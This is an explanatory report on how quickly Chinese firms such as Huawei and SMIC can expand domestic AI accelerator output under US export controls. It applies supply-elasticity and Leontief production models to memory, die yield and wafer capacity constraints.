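# How fast China can scale its own AI chips under memory and yield limits

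## What are the chips, the controls and the question?

An AI accelerator is a packaged chip built for the calculations that train and run AI models. Nvidia, a US company, designs most of the best ones, and TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, makes them in Taiwan. Since October 2022 the US government has restricted sales of these chips to China. It has also restricted the memory and the chipmaking machines that a Chinese company would need to build an equivalent. Chinese companies still build their own accelerators. Huawei, the telecoms equipment maker, leads with its Ascend line, followed by Cambricon, a Beijing chip designer, and several smaller firms. The question is how far and how fast they can raise output to replace the imports China cannot get.

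Almost every production figure in this field is an outsider's estimate. Many come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, or from SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm. Both infer output from factory capacity, memory supplies, trade records and press reports.

### From wafer to finished card

Epoch AI points out that "chip" can mean either one piece of silicon, called a die, or the complete packaged device. An accelerator, or unit, is the packaged device, and it usually holds several dies.

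The processor dies do the arithmetic. A die can be no larger than about 850 square millimetres, so designers who want more computing power put two or more side by side. Huawei's Ascend 910C, its most capable accelerator of 2025, has two dies of roughly 665 square millimetres each. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits next to the processor, in stacks of memory dies that hold the data the processor reads and writes. Both rest on an interposer, usually a slab of silicon that carries dense copper wiring and does no computing. Its thousands of short connections carry far more data per second than connections through a circuit board could.

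Huawei or Cambricon designs the chip, and SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, prints the design onto silicon wafers, layer by layer, with light. The best machines for this use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light and print very fine lines in one pass. SMIC has only older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, so it builds up the finest layers from several exposures. This technique, called multi-patterning, takes longer and creates more chances for defects. The usual measure of a factory's capacity is wafer starts per month, the number of wafers it begins to process. The number of working dies also depends on yield, the share of dies that work.

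CXMT, China's largest memory maker, produces the memory wafers, and Epoch AI counts a lesser-known firm, XMC, as another domestic source of HBM. Turning these wafers into HBM requires running vertical connections through the memory dies, then stacking and bonding them. The Korean and American memory makers do this in-house. In China, the assembly firms JCET and Tongfu are building capacity to do it for CXMT, according to *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis study by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025).

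The last step is advanced packaging, in which an assembly firm mounts the processor dies and memory stacks on the interposer and joins them closely enough to work as one chip. A failure at this step is expensive because it can scrap good dies and good memory together. The finished package goes onto a card or module, which then goes into a server.

Chips designed in China can contain foreign parts. Epoch AI cites a teardown of Huawei's 910C that found processor dies from TSMC and HBM from the Korean makers Samsung and SK Hynix. The division of labour between chip designers and manufacturers is also not settled. Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei is building its own factories, which would free some of SMIC's capacity for Cambricon and others.

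### The controls that act on supply

A ban on finished chips and a ban on inputs push Chinese producers in opposite directions. If Washington bars an Nvidia chip, some of its buyers turn to Huawei, and demand for Ascends goes up. If Washington bars a printing machine or a memory stack, Huawei's suppliers can make less at any price. These are the main measures that reach the inputs, in date order:

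- 2019: ASML, the Dutch company that alone makes EUV machines, has never shipped one to China. The Dutch government, under US pressure, let an export licence lapse in 2019 and has not granted another. Epoch AI expects the lack of advanced machines to hold SMIC to roughly the density of a 5-nanometre process until at least the end of the decade. (The nanometre label names a generation of manufacturing; smaller means denser.)
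- May 2020: the US Commerce Department began to require a licence of any chipmaker, in any country, that used US technology to make chips of Huawei's design. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September, though Huawei later got TSMC dies in breach of the controls.
- October 2022: the department restricted sales to China of top accelerators, among them Nvidia's A100 and H100. The same rules covered equipment for making advanced processors and memory.
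- October 2023: it tightened the chip limits, which caught the slowed-down versions that Nvidia had designed for China, and lengthened the equipment list. The older DUV machines remained a gap. Patel and colleagues wrote in 2025 that China could still buy ASML's NXT:1980, which they consider perfectly capable of 7-nanometre-class work.
- December 2024: the department announced controls on HBM on 2 December, with full compliance due on the 31st.
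- November 2026: a new rule made it harder for Chinese designers to use foreign factories. A chipmaker or assembly firm must already presume that an advanced processor from an unapproved designer is a controlled data-centre chip. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's client note, explains that the rule leaves fewer ways to rebut that presumption.

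The timing of the controls has mattered as much as their content. Patel and colleagues point out that Japan and the Netherlands often match new US equipment controls six months late, or never, and that Chinese firms use the gap to order years' worth of machines. Part of the capacity that SMIC and CXMT can still add therefore depends on machines they bought before the controls on them took effect.

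### What Nvidia may sell in December 2026

In practice, Nvidia can sell very little to China. Its Blackwell generation remains under US export controls. Nvidia has a legal route to sell the older H200 but is no longer using it. A weaker graphics card, the RTX Pro 5500, complies with the US limits, but Nvidia cannot supply nearly enough of them.

China's access to US AI chips has changed repeatedly. According to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, the Trump administration halted exports of the H20, a processor designed to meet the US limits, in April 2025 and reversed itself three months later. In January 2026 Washington began to review H200 applications case by case, with a 25% tariff on chips that enter the United States on their way to China, and it approved sales to ten Chinese companies. On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors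 that the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of these chips in China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Jensen Huang has since returned as chief executive, but Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, published on 4 December, do not expect the old arrangement to return.

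For much of the year, Beijing has restricted H200 purchases more tightly than Washington has. It lets companies buy some of the chips but withholds approval for large volumes. Its reasons conflict: analysts cited in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) say it wants to ease a temporary shortage of chips for training models while keeping self-sufficiency as its aim. In August, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) put each company's US-licensed allowance at up to 100,000 units, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. By early November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong and several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each, according to *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (AsiaOne, 2026), also from Reuters.

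Orders for the RTX Pro 5500 suggest how much demand is unmet. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million of the cards, at a combined list price above $35 billion. In October, Stan (2026) wrote in *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* that Nvidia might fill only 5% to 10% of those orders. A later Tom's Hardware article, *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order*, puts the orders at $70 billion and the share Nvidia can fill at 1%. These orders probably overstate what the buyers would take, since a customer who expects to receive a tenth of an order has good reason to inflate it.

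Chinese companies can also rent Nvidia chips abroad, but this is becoming harder too. Under the rule of 19 November 2026, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance. US regulators calculate this measure by multiplying a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s, a small cluster for these companies. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts qualifying US-owned buyers.

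### Supply elasticity and three horizons

Scarcity shows up in prices. By the end of October 2026 sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price of a year earlier, a source told Reuters. Supply elasticity measures how much more producers make when buyers will pay more. It is the percentage change in the quantity supplied, divided by the percentage change in price that brings it about, over a stated period. With invented numbers:

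If the price of an accelerator rises 20%, from 100,000 to 120,000 yuan, and annual output rises 10%, from 500,000 to 550,000 units, the elasticity of output with respect to price is 10 ÷ 20 = 0.5.

At an elasticity of zero, a higher price makes sellers richer and adds no chips. Above one, output grows faster than the price.

Real estimates tend to go wrong in judging how much of a rise in output the higher price brought about. Suppose that Huawei, in the example, would have raised output by 8% anyway, because SMIC had finished a factory or a ministry had paid for one. Then only the other two percentage points are a response to price, and the elasticity falls from 0.5 to 0.1. Chinese output has grown while prices, subsidies, state pressure to buy local and the controls themselves were all changing, so a rise in output alongside a rise in price is, on its own, weak evidence of how much producers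 respond to price. An accelerator also needs several inputs at once, and the scarcest can limit how much accelerator output responds.

How much time producers have matters just as much.

Over a few months, the factories and stocks of parts are fixed. Huawei can use its stored memory sooner and package the parts it already has, but that mostly moves output from one quarter to another.

Over one to three years, companies can reassign capacity and improve yields. Patel and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that SMIC gave a fairly small share of its capacity to Ascend dies, because smaller phone processors made better business sense, and that this could change quickly. CXMT could also convert ordinary memory lines to HBM, although it had not then installed the tools to do so. A high price can make an Ascend die a better use of a wafer than a phone chip and make a poor yield tolerable.

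Beyond three years, new factories and new kinds of machine become relevant. For the machines, engineering may matter more than price. Epoch AI thinks China's own advanced lithography machines are unlikely to arrive until after 2030, however much buyers would pay to have them sooner.

### Four ways to say "how much"

Estimates of Chinese output come in dies, in units, in H100-equivalents and in memory bandwidth, and they can disagree without anybody being wrong.

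Die counts measure what SMIC can make, but an accelerator also needs memory. A 910C uses two processor dies and, according to Patel and colleagues, about eight stacks of HBM. A thousand good dies are enough for 500 units, but a maker with only 3,200 memory stacks could finish just 400, leaving 200 dies unused. Memory is then the binding constraint, the input whose shortage limits total output, and more dies would not help. Die counts are also hard to compare across years because die sizes change. Huawei's accelerator for 2026, the Ascend 950, has two dies of about 400 square millimetres each, compared with 665 for each die in the 910C. By area alone, a wafer fits about 66% more of the smaller dies, before any change in yield, so SMIC's die count could rise sharply without any extra wafers.

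A unit is one finished accelerator, however weak or strong. H100-equivalents adjust for strength by dividing a chip's peak computing speed by that of Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI rates the Ascend 950 at about half an H100. Its estimates for 2026 put Huawei's output at a quarter of Nvidia's in units but below 4% in H100-equivalents. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so the 600,000 H200s in the Hong Kong stockpile come to about 600,000 H100-equivalents, compared with the 880,000 that Epoch AI expects from Huawei in all of 2026.

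Peak speed is a theoretical figure. Epoch AI cautions that it doesn't account for memory or for Huawei's software, which trails Nvidia's. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which data reaches the processor, matters most when a model is generating its answer, because the chip must read the model's weights repeatedly. It matters less when the model is processing the prompt. Huawei sells the Ascend 950 in two versions for this reason. The 950DT has HBM and moves 4 terabytes per second. The 950PR moves 1.6 terabytes per second and has the same processor dies but, Epoch AI infers, a cheaper and slower memory related to the LPDDR in phones. The two versions count the same in dies, units and H100-equivalents, although the 950DT has two and a half times the bandwidth.

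Elasticity also depends on how output is measured. A maker that produces 100 of the HBM version a year might respond to a 20% price rise by adding ten of the slower version, because it can get no more HBM. Its output would rise 10% in units and in H100-equivalents, for an elasticity of 0.5, but total bandwidth would rise only 4%, for an elasticity of 0.2.

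## How do scarce inputs set the elasticity of supply?

Economists have a standard model for a product that needs fixed amounts of several inputs: the Leontief production function, which takes its name from the economist Wassily Leontief. Output equals the smallest of several inputs, after dividing each by the amount that one unit needs. *Economic Networks* (2022), a mathematical textbook, calls Leontief's model too simple for some purposes but a useful building block for better ones. For accelerators it looks like this:

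Finished units = packaging yield × the smallest of (good dies ÷ dies per unit, memory stacks ÷ stacks per unit, packaging capacity)

Packaging capacity is the number of packages that assembly firms can start in a year. Packaging yield is the share of those packages that work.

In this invented example, each unit needs two dies and eight memory stacks. The makers have a million good dies, 3.2 million stacks and the capacity to package 600,000 units a year, and 90% of packages work. They have enough dies for 500,000 units but enough memory for only 400,000, so they start 400,000 packages and finish 360,000 working units. The table varies one of these numbers at a time.

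| Change | Dies allow | Memory allows | Packaging allows | Finished units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500,000 | 400,000 | 600,000 | 360,000 |
| Twice the dies | 1,000,000 | 400,000 | 600,000 | 360,000 |
| Twice the packaging capacity | 500,000 | 400,000 | 1,200,000 | 360,000 |
| Twice the memory | 500,000 | 800,000 | 600,000 | 450,000 |
| Packaging yield of 95% | 500,000 | 400,000 | 600,000 | 380,000 |

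Memory is the binding constraint, so doubling the supply of dies or the packaging capacity doesn't raise chip output. Doubling the memory raises output by only 25%, because the makers then run out of dies. A better packaging yield raises output whichever input is binding, because each failed package wastes some of that input. Epoch AI considers high-bandwidth memory Huawei's binding constraint in 2026.

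### From the inputs' elasticities to the accelerator's

The quantities in that table are fixed, but over time a higher price increases the supply of each input, some much more than others. We can work out how the supply of accelerators responds to price if we assume that every accelerator needs the same amount of a given input, and that competition keeps an accelerator's price equal to the cost of its inputs.

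The standard source for this approach is Marshall's *Principles of Economics* (1890). His example is a knife, whose supply price is the price of a blade plus the price of a handle, ignoring the cost of joining them. Economists still use the same two assumptions. For example, *What Does Theory Imply About Determinants of The Elasticity of Housing Supply In Cities?* (Broxterman, Liu and Yezer, 2023) starts from a city where each house needs a fixed amount of land and building inputs, and where competition sets its rent equal to the cost of the two.

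Now suppose that accelerator makers want to produce 1% more. They need 1% more of every input. If an input's supply elasticity is 0.2, its price has to rise by 1 ÷ 0.2, or 5%, to bring out that extra 1%. If the input makes up 40% of the cost of a unit, its dearer price adds 2% to the price of the unit. Adding up these contributions gives the percentage rise in the accelerator's price that goes with 1% more output. That is the inverse of the accelerator's supply elasticity, E:

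1/E = s₁/e₁ + s₂/e₂ + s₃/e₃ + …

Here s is an input's share of the cost and e is its supply elasticity. Take an invented unit that costs 100,000 yuan, and ask what 10% more output would require:

| Input | Cost per unit before | Supply elasticity | Price rise needed | Cost per unit after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 40,000 yuan | 0.2 | 50% | 60,000 yuan |
| Dies | 30,000 yuan | 1 | 10% | 33,000 yuan |
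| Everything else | 30,000 yuan | 5 | 2% | 30,600 yuan |
| Whole unit | 100,000 yuan | 0.42 | 23.6% | 123,600 yuan |

The accelerator's elasticity of supply is 10 ÷ 23.6, or about 0.42. The price has to rise by 23,600 yuan, and memory accounts for 20,000 of that.

Doubling memory's elasticity, from 0.2 to 0.4, raises E to 0.74, while doubling that of the dies, from 1 to 2, raises E only to 0.45. Even if SMIC could supply any number of dies at today's price, E would reach only 0.49. Memory alone contributes 2 to the sum on the right of the formula, so no improvement in the other inputs can raise E above 0.5.

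With a hard cap on memory, the elasticity of memory supply is zero, and because inputs are used in fixed proportions, so is E. Wohlgenant and Haidacher, in *Approaches to Modeling Retail-Farm Price Spreads and Derived Demand Relationships* (1991), a bibliography for the US Department of Agriculture, summarise a 1962 analysis by the economist G.E. Brandow that lets producers swap one input for another. In Brandow's model, output is fixed if all the inputs are fixed, but an accelerator maker that cannot swap inputs is unable to raise output if even one input is fixed.

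The formula should use the elasticities facing accelerator makers, which can be much higher than those of the whole industry that makes the input. As Marshall points out, most inputs have competing uses. Suppose accelerators take 10% of a foundry's wafers and phone chips take the rest. If the foundry moves 1% of its total wafers from phones to accelerators, the supply of accelerator dies rises by 10% without any new machines. This works only until the phone wafers run out.

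The formula is also reliable only for small changes. After the 10% expansion in the table, memory makes up 49% of the cost of a unit, up from 40%. If the inputs' own elasticities stay the same, E falls to about 0.36, so the next 10% expansion needs a bigger price rise than the first. Marshall warned that such curves have practical value only close to the equilibrium they start from. An elasticity estimated from a 10% rise in output is therefore a poor guide to the price rise needed to triple output.

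A smaller supply is not always a less elastic one. In their simplest model, Broxterman and colleagues find that a rule which takes the same fraction of land out of use everywhere leaves the elasticity of housing supply unchanged, although it leaves room for fewer houses. In the same way, a control that halved the memory on offer at every price would leave memory's elasticity at 0.2. (E would still fall somewhat as memory took up more of the cost.)

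Cutting off imports altogether is worse because it removes the source of supply that responds most to price. A Chinese company that could buy memory on the world market would be one customer among many and might face a supply elasticity of, say, 10. With the other numbers unchanged, E would be 2.5. If the company had to rely on domestic memory with an elasticity of 0.2, E would drop to 0.42.

### The price of the scarce input

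When one input limits output, its price can rise to include most of what buyers will pay for the finished product. Marshall explains this with a strike by plasterers. Builders finish fewer houses, so houses sell for more, while bricks and carpentry cost no more than before and probably less. The most that builders will offer for plastering is the price of a house minus the cost of everything else in it.

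The same calculation applies to memory. Suppose a memory shortage limits output to 360,000 accelerators, and buyers bid the price of each one up from 100,000 to 150,000 yuan. If the dies and other parts still cost 60,000 yuan, the memory in each accelerator can sell for up to 90,000 yuan instead of 40,000. A 50% rise in the accelerator's price therefore raises the maximum price of its memory by 125%.

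If the memory makers cannot increase output, the extra 50,000 yuan per unit adds up to 18 billion yuan a year but buys no additional accelerators. Who gets the money depends on the contracts. A designer with a long-term supply deal at the old price keeps the extra margin, and the quoted price of memory then does not reflect the shortage.

If memory supply can respond, a high price increases it by covering the cost of converting ordinary memory lines, running a process that ruins many stacks, and smuggling. The high price can also disappear quickly. In the first example, once there is enough memory for 500,000 units, the number of dies limits output. More memory then adds no output, and the premium moves to the dies. A company deciding whether to build a memory factory therefore has to guess how long the shortage will last after the factory is built.

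The size of a price spike is a poor measure of how important an input is to the product. One of Marshall's conditions for a very large price rise is that the input makes up only a small part of the total cost. Suppose the missing part normally costs 2,000 yuan per unit, and buyers again pay 150,000 yuan for a finished accelerator. The part's price could then rise to 52,000 yuan, or 26 times its old level. The price of memory would little more than double under the same conditions.

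### Stocks and flows

Both the model and the formula cover flows, the amounts that factories make each year, not stockpiles. A chipmaker can temporarily raise output above what new production would support by drawing on stockpiled memory, but it can use each stack only once.

Suppose domestic factories make 1.6 million stacks of memory in the first year and raise output by 25% a year. Chipmakers also hold a stockpile of 3.2 million foreign stacks and use half in each of the first two years. Each unit still needs eight stacks, 90% of packages still work, and no other input is scarce.

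| Year | New stacks | Stacks from the stockpile | Finished units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 million | 1.6 million | 360,000 |
| 2 | 2.0 million | 1.6 million | 405,000 |
| 3 | 2.5 million | None | 281,000 |

Output falls by about 30% in the third year even though domestic memory production grows by a quarter. To hold output at 405,000 units, the factories would have had to raise memory production by 80% that year. Epoch AI expects something similar in China, where it models the foreign memory stockpile running out in 2026. After that, accelerator output depends on how much memory Chinese factories make and how much smugglers bring in each year, and the smuggled supply is unreliable.

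Stockpiles can make supply look far more elastic than it is. Without the stored memory, the makers in this example would have finished 180,000 units in the first year. If the price of accelerators rose 20% and the makers drew on the stockpile in response, output would double, for an apparent elasticity of 5, even though memory production had not increased. An estimate based only on the years when the stockpile was available would greatly overstate how much a further price rise could increase output.

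The owner of a stockpile also has to consider next year's price. If it expects new export controls to make memory even more expensive, it may do better to hold back its memory stacks, which can reduce chip output now. If it expects domestic factories to catch up soon, it has good reason to use the stacks while they are still worth a lot.

Stored parts matter most over a few months because new ones take months to arrive. Epoch AI assumes it takes five months to get from starting a memory wafer to finishing an accelerator, so wafers started after July become accelerators the following year. A price rise in the autumn can therefore raise that year's output only through parts that already exist.

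Production theory gives a more general reason why supply is less elastic over short periods. *Production Theory*, Clemson University lecture notes from 2003, proves that a firm's marginal cost, the cost of one more unit, rises more steeply with output when the firm cannot change one of its inputs. In the three-input example, a memory elasticity of 0.05 over a few months would put E at 0.12. If memory's elasticity reached 1 after several years and nothing else changed, E would be 1.3.

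### Where the model fails

Chip designers can change the mix of inputs when one is scarce. Marshall notes that people use less plaster in their houses when it becomes expensive. Huawei made a similar adjustment by using slower memory in its Ascend 950PR.

Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Clemson University defines it as the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs for each 1% change in their relative price. A Leontief function has a σ of zero. If σ is above zero and the same for every pair of inputs, makers cut back on any input whose price rises faster than the accelerator's, and the formula becomes:

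E = 1 ÷ [s₁/(e₁ + σ) + s₂/(e₂ + σ) + s₃/(e₃ + σ) + …] − σ

With the numbers used above, a σ of only 0.2 raises E from 0.42 to 0.56. The effect matters more under a hard cap on memory, where E rises from zero to 0.23. This fits Richard Muth's 1964 result, reported by Wohlgenant and Haidacher, that an industry's supply is more elastic when its inputs are easier to substitute. They also cite Milton Friedman's view that assuming fixed proportions works best for short-run problems, and that the error from this assumption grows with the time allowed for adjustment.

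Costs can also fall as output grows. The worked example assumes that buying more of an input always raises its price, which is reasonable over a year or two. Over longer periods, a chipmaker that processes more wafers learns to ruin a smaller share of them. Marshall allowed for supply prices that fall with output when producers have had time to adjust fully. Output can then rise while the price falls, and a simple calculation would give a negative elasticity for an industry that is expanding well.

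The state can direct inputs to a favoured company even if another would pay more, so estimates of supply elasticity should specify whose output they cover. If officials moved memory from Cambricon to Huawei, Huawei's output would rise and its supply would look elastic, but China as a whole might produce no more chips. The division of Chinese memory among chip designers is uncertain. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's high-bandwidth memory in 2026 and a smaller share after that as rival designers expand.

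A poor division of inputs among companies can also reduce total output. Suppose one company has dies for 300,000 units and memory for 200,000, while another has dies for 200,000 and memory for 250,000. Unless they trade, each can make only 200,000 units, or 400,000 in total before packaging losses, because the first runs out of memory and the second runs out of dies. The combined national supply would be enough for 450,000. National totals therefore give an upper limit on output.

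The assumption about prices is probably the weakest, because a company like Huawei may have reasons to charge less than its inputs cost. It might accept a loss to win customers from Nvidia, or the government might cover part of the cost. In the earlier table, 10% more output raised the unit cost by 23.6%. If Huawei raised its price by only 10% and absorbed the rest, an outsider would measure an elasticity of 1, more than double the true figure of 0.42. Supply would be just as hard to expand, and someone would have to keep paying the difference.

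Huawei could also keep its price fixed and ration its chips, serving state-backed buyers first and making others wait. The official price would then not reflect the shortage, and it couldn't be used to calculate the elasticity of supply because the price change would be zero. Resale prices and waiting times would be better evidence of scarcity, although resale prices in a small grey market may differ from what most buyers would pay.

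## How many working processor dies can SMIC make?

The number of working dies SMIC can make depends on how many wafers it processes, how many dies fit on each wafer and what share of those dies work. The company publishes its total capacity for all products, but not the wafer count or yield of its advanced lines. Outside estimates of each differ by a factor of two or more. The wafer count and yield both depend heavily on how SMIC prints its finest circuits.

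### Fine lines from coarse light

The hardest features to print are rows of parallel lines: the silicon fins in the transistors and the thinnest copper wires above them. Engineers describe them by their pitch, the distance from one line to the next. In one exposure, a DUV machine can print lines at a pitch of about 80 nanometres. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, cut open a Huawei phone chip for SemiAnalysis and found wires at a pitch of 32.5 nanometres. SMIC gets there by using each printed line as a mould for two thinner ones:

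1. A DUV machine prints lines 80 nanometres apart, and an etching machine carves them into a temporary layer.
2. A deposition machine coats the lines, including their sides, with a thin, even film.
3. An etching machine removes the film from the tops of the lines and the floor between them, which leaves a thin wall on each side of every line.
4. Another etch removes the original lines. Two walls now stand where each line was, so the pitch is 40 nanometres.
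5. A final etch transfers the pattern of the walls into the layer below.

This is self-aligned double patterning. Repeating steps 2 to 4 with the walls as the new starting lines is called quadruple patterning, and it halves the pitch again, to 20 nanometres. Ahmad and Wagner infer from the spacing that SMIC uses it for the fins, which start as lines 128 nanometres apart and end up 32 apart, and for the tightest layer of wires. The next two layers, at 38 and 40 nanometres, need only double patterning.

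The walls form long, unbroken lines, so SMIC has to expose the wafer again to cut them into the segments a circuit needs. For features that don't form neat rows, such as the holes that connect one layer to the next, it can split the pattern across two or more exposures.

Every extra exposure takes up time on a machine that SMIC can't easily replace. If a factory's DUV machines can make 3 million exposures a month and each wafer needs 60, the factory can process 50,000 wafers a month. If a finer process needs 75 exposures per wafer, the same machines can process only 40,000. Each wafer also spends longer in the deposition and etching machines under the finer process.

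The extra steps also ruin more dies. Each exposure has to line up with the pattern already on the wafer to within a few nanometres, and each coating or etch can leave a stray particle or an uneven line.

### N+2, N+3 and N+4

SMIC's 7-nanometre-class processes are N+1, N+2 and N+3. N+2 reached the market in late 2023 in the Kirin 9000S, a Huawei phone processor. 3DTested argues that it made sense to refine the process on this chip, which measures about 107 square millimetres, before making Ascend dies six times as large.

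SMIC's next process was N+3, used in the Kirin 9030 that Ahmad and Wagner took apart. It fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, slightly more than the 108 million of TSMC's N6 process. TSMC reaches that density with a wire pitch of about 40 nanometres, which doesn't need quadruple patterning. N+2's tightest wires also had a pitch of about 40 nanometres, so SMIC had to adopt quadruple patterning in its wiring to make N+3 denser.

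Epoch AI expects SMIC to use N+3 for the Ascend 950 and its successor, the 960, and probably N+4 for the Ascend 970 in late 2028. N+4 is still a projection, but Ahmad and Wagner estimate that it could reach 138 million transistors per square millimetre, about the density of TSMC's 5-nanometre process, if SMIC extends quadruple patterning to at least one more layer of wires. They expect this to be harder than the move from N+2 to N+3 and to leave less margin for error. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, similarly forecasts that SMIC will stay at 7 nanometres, or perhaps a flawed version of 5, for many years.

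### Why large dies fail more often

A simple formula links yield to die size:

Y = exp(−A × D)

Y is the share of dies that work, A is the area of a die in square centimetres, and D is the average number of fatal defects per square centimetre, so A × D is the average number of fatal defects on a die. If these defects land at random, the exponential gives the share of dies that have none.

To illustrate the effect, Epoch AI assumes that 70% of dies work for the Kirin 9020, a phone chip of 137 square millimetres. This implies 0.26 defects per square centimetre, because exp(−1.37 × 0.26) is 0.70. The table uses the same defect density for the two Ascend dies on a standard 300-millimetre wafer. The number of dies per wafer accounts for the space lost where rectangular dies don't fit the wafer's round edge.

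| Die | Area | Dies per wafer | Yield | Good dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9020 | 137 mm² | about 460 | 70% | about 320 |
| Ascend 950 | 400 mm² | about 143 | 35% | about 50 |
| Ascend 910C | 665 mm² | about 78 | 18% | about 14 |

Each accelerator needs two dies, so a wafer provides enough for seven 910Cs or 25 Ascend 950s. The 950's smaller dies explain part of the difference, but a wafer of them also contains about twice as much working silicon. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* suggests that Chinese designers could get reasonable yields by using advanced packaging to join smaller dies.

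The formula also shows how much extra exposures can reduce output. Suppose each exposure in the factory above, with its related steps, adds 0.004 defects per square centimetre. Going from 60 exposures to 75 raises the defect density from 0.24 to 0.30, which cuts the yield of a 665 mm² die from 20% to 14%. The factory also processes a fifth fewer wafers, so its output of good dies falls by 46%.

A denser process can still increase the number of working dies. On N+4, the circuits of a 400 mm² die would fit into about 330 mm². At 0.26 defects per square centimetre, a wafer would then provide about 75 good dies instead of 50. That gain would disappear if N+4 raised the defect density to about 0.38, or at a lower density if the extra exposures also reduced the number of wafers SMIC could process.

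Defects often cluster, which leaves more dies without defects than the formula predicts, but some dies with no fatal defect run too slowly or use too much power to be sold. The 35% yield estimate for the Ascend 950 assumes that N+3, the process SMIC uses to make it, has the same defect density as N+2, the process used for the Kirin 9020. TrendForce's *Huawei’s Ascend 920 Reportedly Set for 2H25* (2025) cites doubts in the Taiwanese press about N+3's yield. At 0.4 defects per square centimetre, 20% of the 950's dies would work, or about 29 per wafer.

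### The yields people report

CSIS's *Contextualizing the National Security Concerns over China’s Domestically Produced High-End Chip* warned that the yield of SMIC's first 7-nanometre phone chip could be as low as 15%.

In February 2025 the Financial Times reported that the yield of Huawei's latest AI chips had reached nearly 40%, up from 20% a year earlier. According to TrendForce's *China Advances in AI Chips* (2025), this made the Ascend line profitable for the first time, and Huawei was aiming for a 60% yield. Tsai and Li's *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable* identifies the chip as the 910C and the process as N+2. For a 665 mm² die, a 40% yield implies 0.14 defects per square centimetre, about half the density in Epoch AI's example.

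Other estimates from 2025 are lower. CSIS put SMIC's 7-nanometre yield at 20% for fully functional chips, according to Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*. Zafar's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%* reports that the investment bank expected a yield of 30% for the Ascend 910B by the end of 2025 and 70% by 2027. The 910B has one die, and the 910C has two of the same type. Raising the yield from 30% to 70% would require cutting the defect density from 0.18 to 0.05, or by about 70%, in two years.

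The term "fully functional" may explain much of the gap between 20% and 40%. An AI processor contains many copies of the same computing core. If one core has a defect, the maker can switch it off and sell the die as a slightly weaker product.

If a 665 mm² die has cores covering 60% of its area, and there are 0.26 defects per square centimetre, about 18% of the dies will have no defects. Another 18% will have a single defect that falls in a core, so selling those as well doubles the yield to 36%. Accepting dies with two damaged cores raises it to about 46%. Reported yields of 20% and 40% could therefore describe the same wafers, depending on whether dies with damaged cores are counted.

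CSIS's sources said that roughly 75% of 910Cs survived packaging. If the Financial Times's 40% yield refers to finished chips rather than dies, it would mean that about 53% of the dies worked.

It is also unclear how far the 910C figures reflect SMIC's own production. TSMC made many of the dies, and McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* raised the possibility in December 2025 that SMIC had made few or none. The evidence is indirect. Huawei's roadmap shows the Ascend 950 as slightly weaker than the 910C, which could mean that SMIC struggled to make the older design. Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank the dies to improve yield. Either explanation suggests that SMIC found 665 mm² dies hard to make.

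Later evidence gives little sign of a breakthrough. A Tom's Hardware article on Cambricon's production plans for 2026 put the yield of the company's chips at SMIC at about 20%. SMIC's gross margin fell to 19.2% in the last quarter of 2025, which SMIC blamed mainly on the depreciation of new equipment. The Chinese news site Sina attributed more of the fall to low yields at 7 nanometres, according to TrendForce's *SMIC Posts Record $9.3B in 2025 Sales* (2026).

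### How many advanced wafers?

Estimates of SMIC's advanced capacity mostly predate 2026. The National (2025) reported that the investment bank Jefferies expected nearly 50,000 wafers a month in 2025. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called their forecast conservative.

A newer figure is much lower. In February 2026, Nikkei's sources put China's total output of 7-nanometre-class and finer chips at under 20,000 wafers, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026).

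| Estimate | What it counts | Wafers per month |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS's sources, December 2024 | What SMIC's DUV machines could handle, at 14 nm and finer | 85,000 |
| Jefferies, June 2025 | SMIC's advanced capacity in 2025 | nearly 50,000 |
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and finer, end of 2025 | 45,000 |
| Morgan Stanley, 2025 | SMIC's wafers for AI chips only, in 2025 | 7,000 |
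| Nikkei's sources, February 2026 | All Chinese output at 7 nm and finer | under 20,000 |

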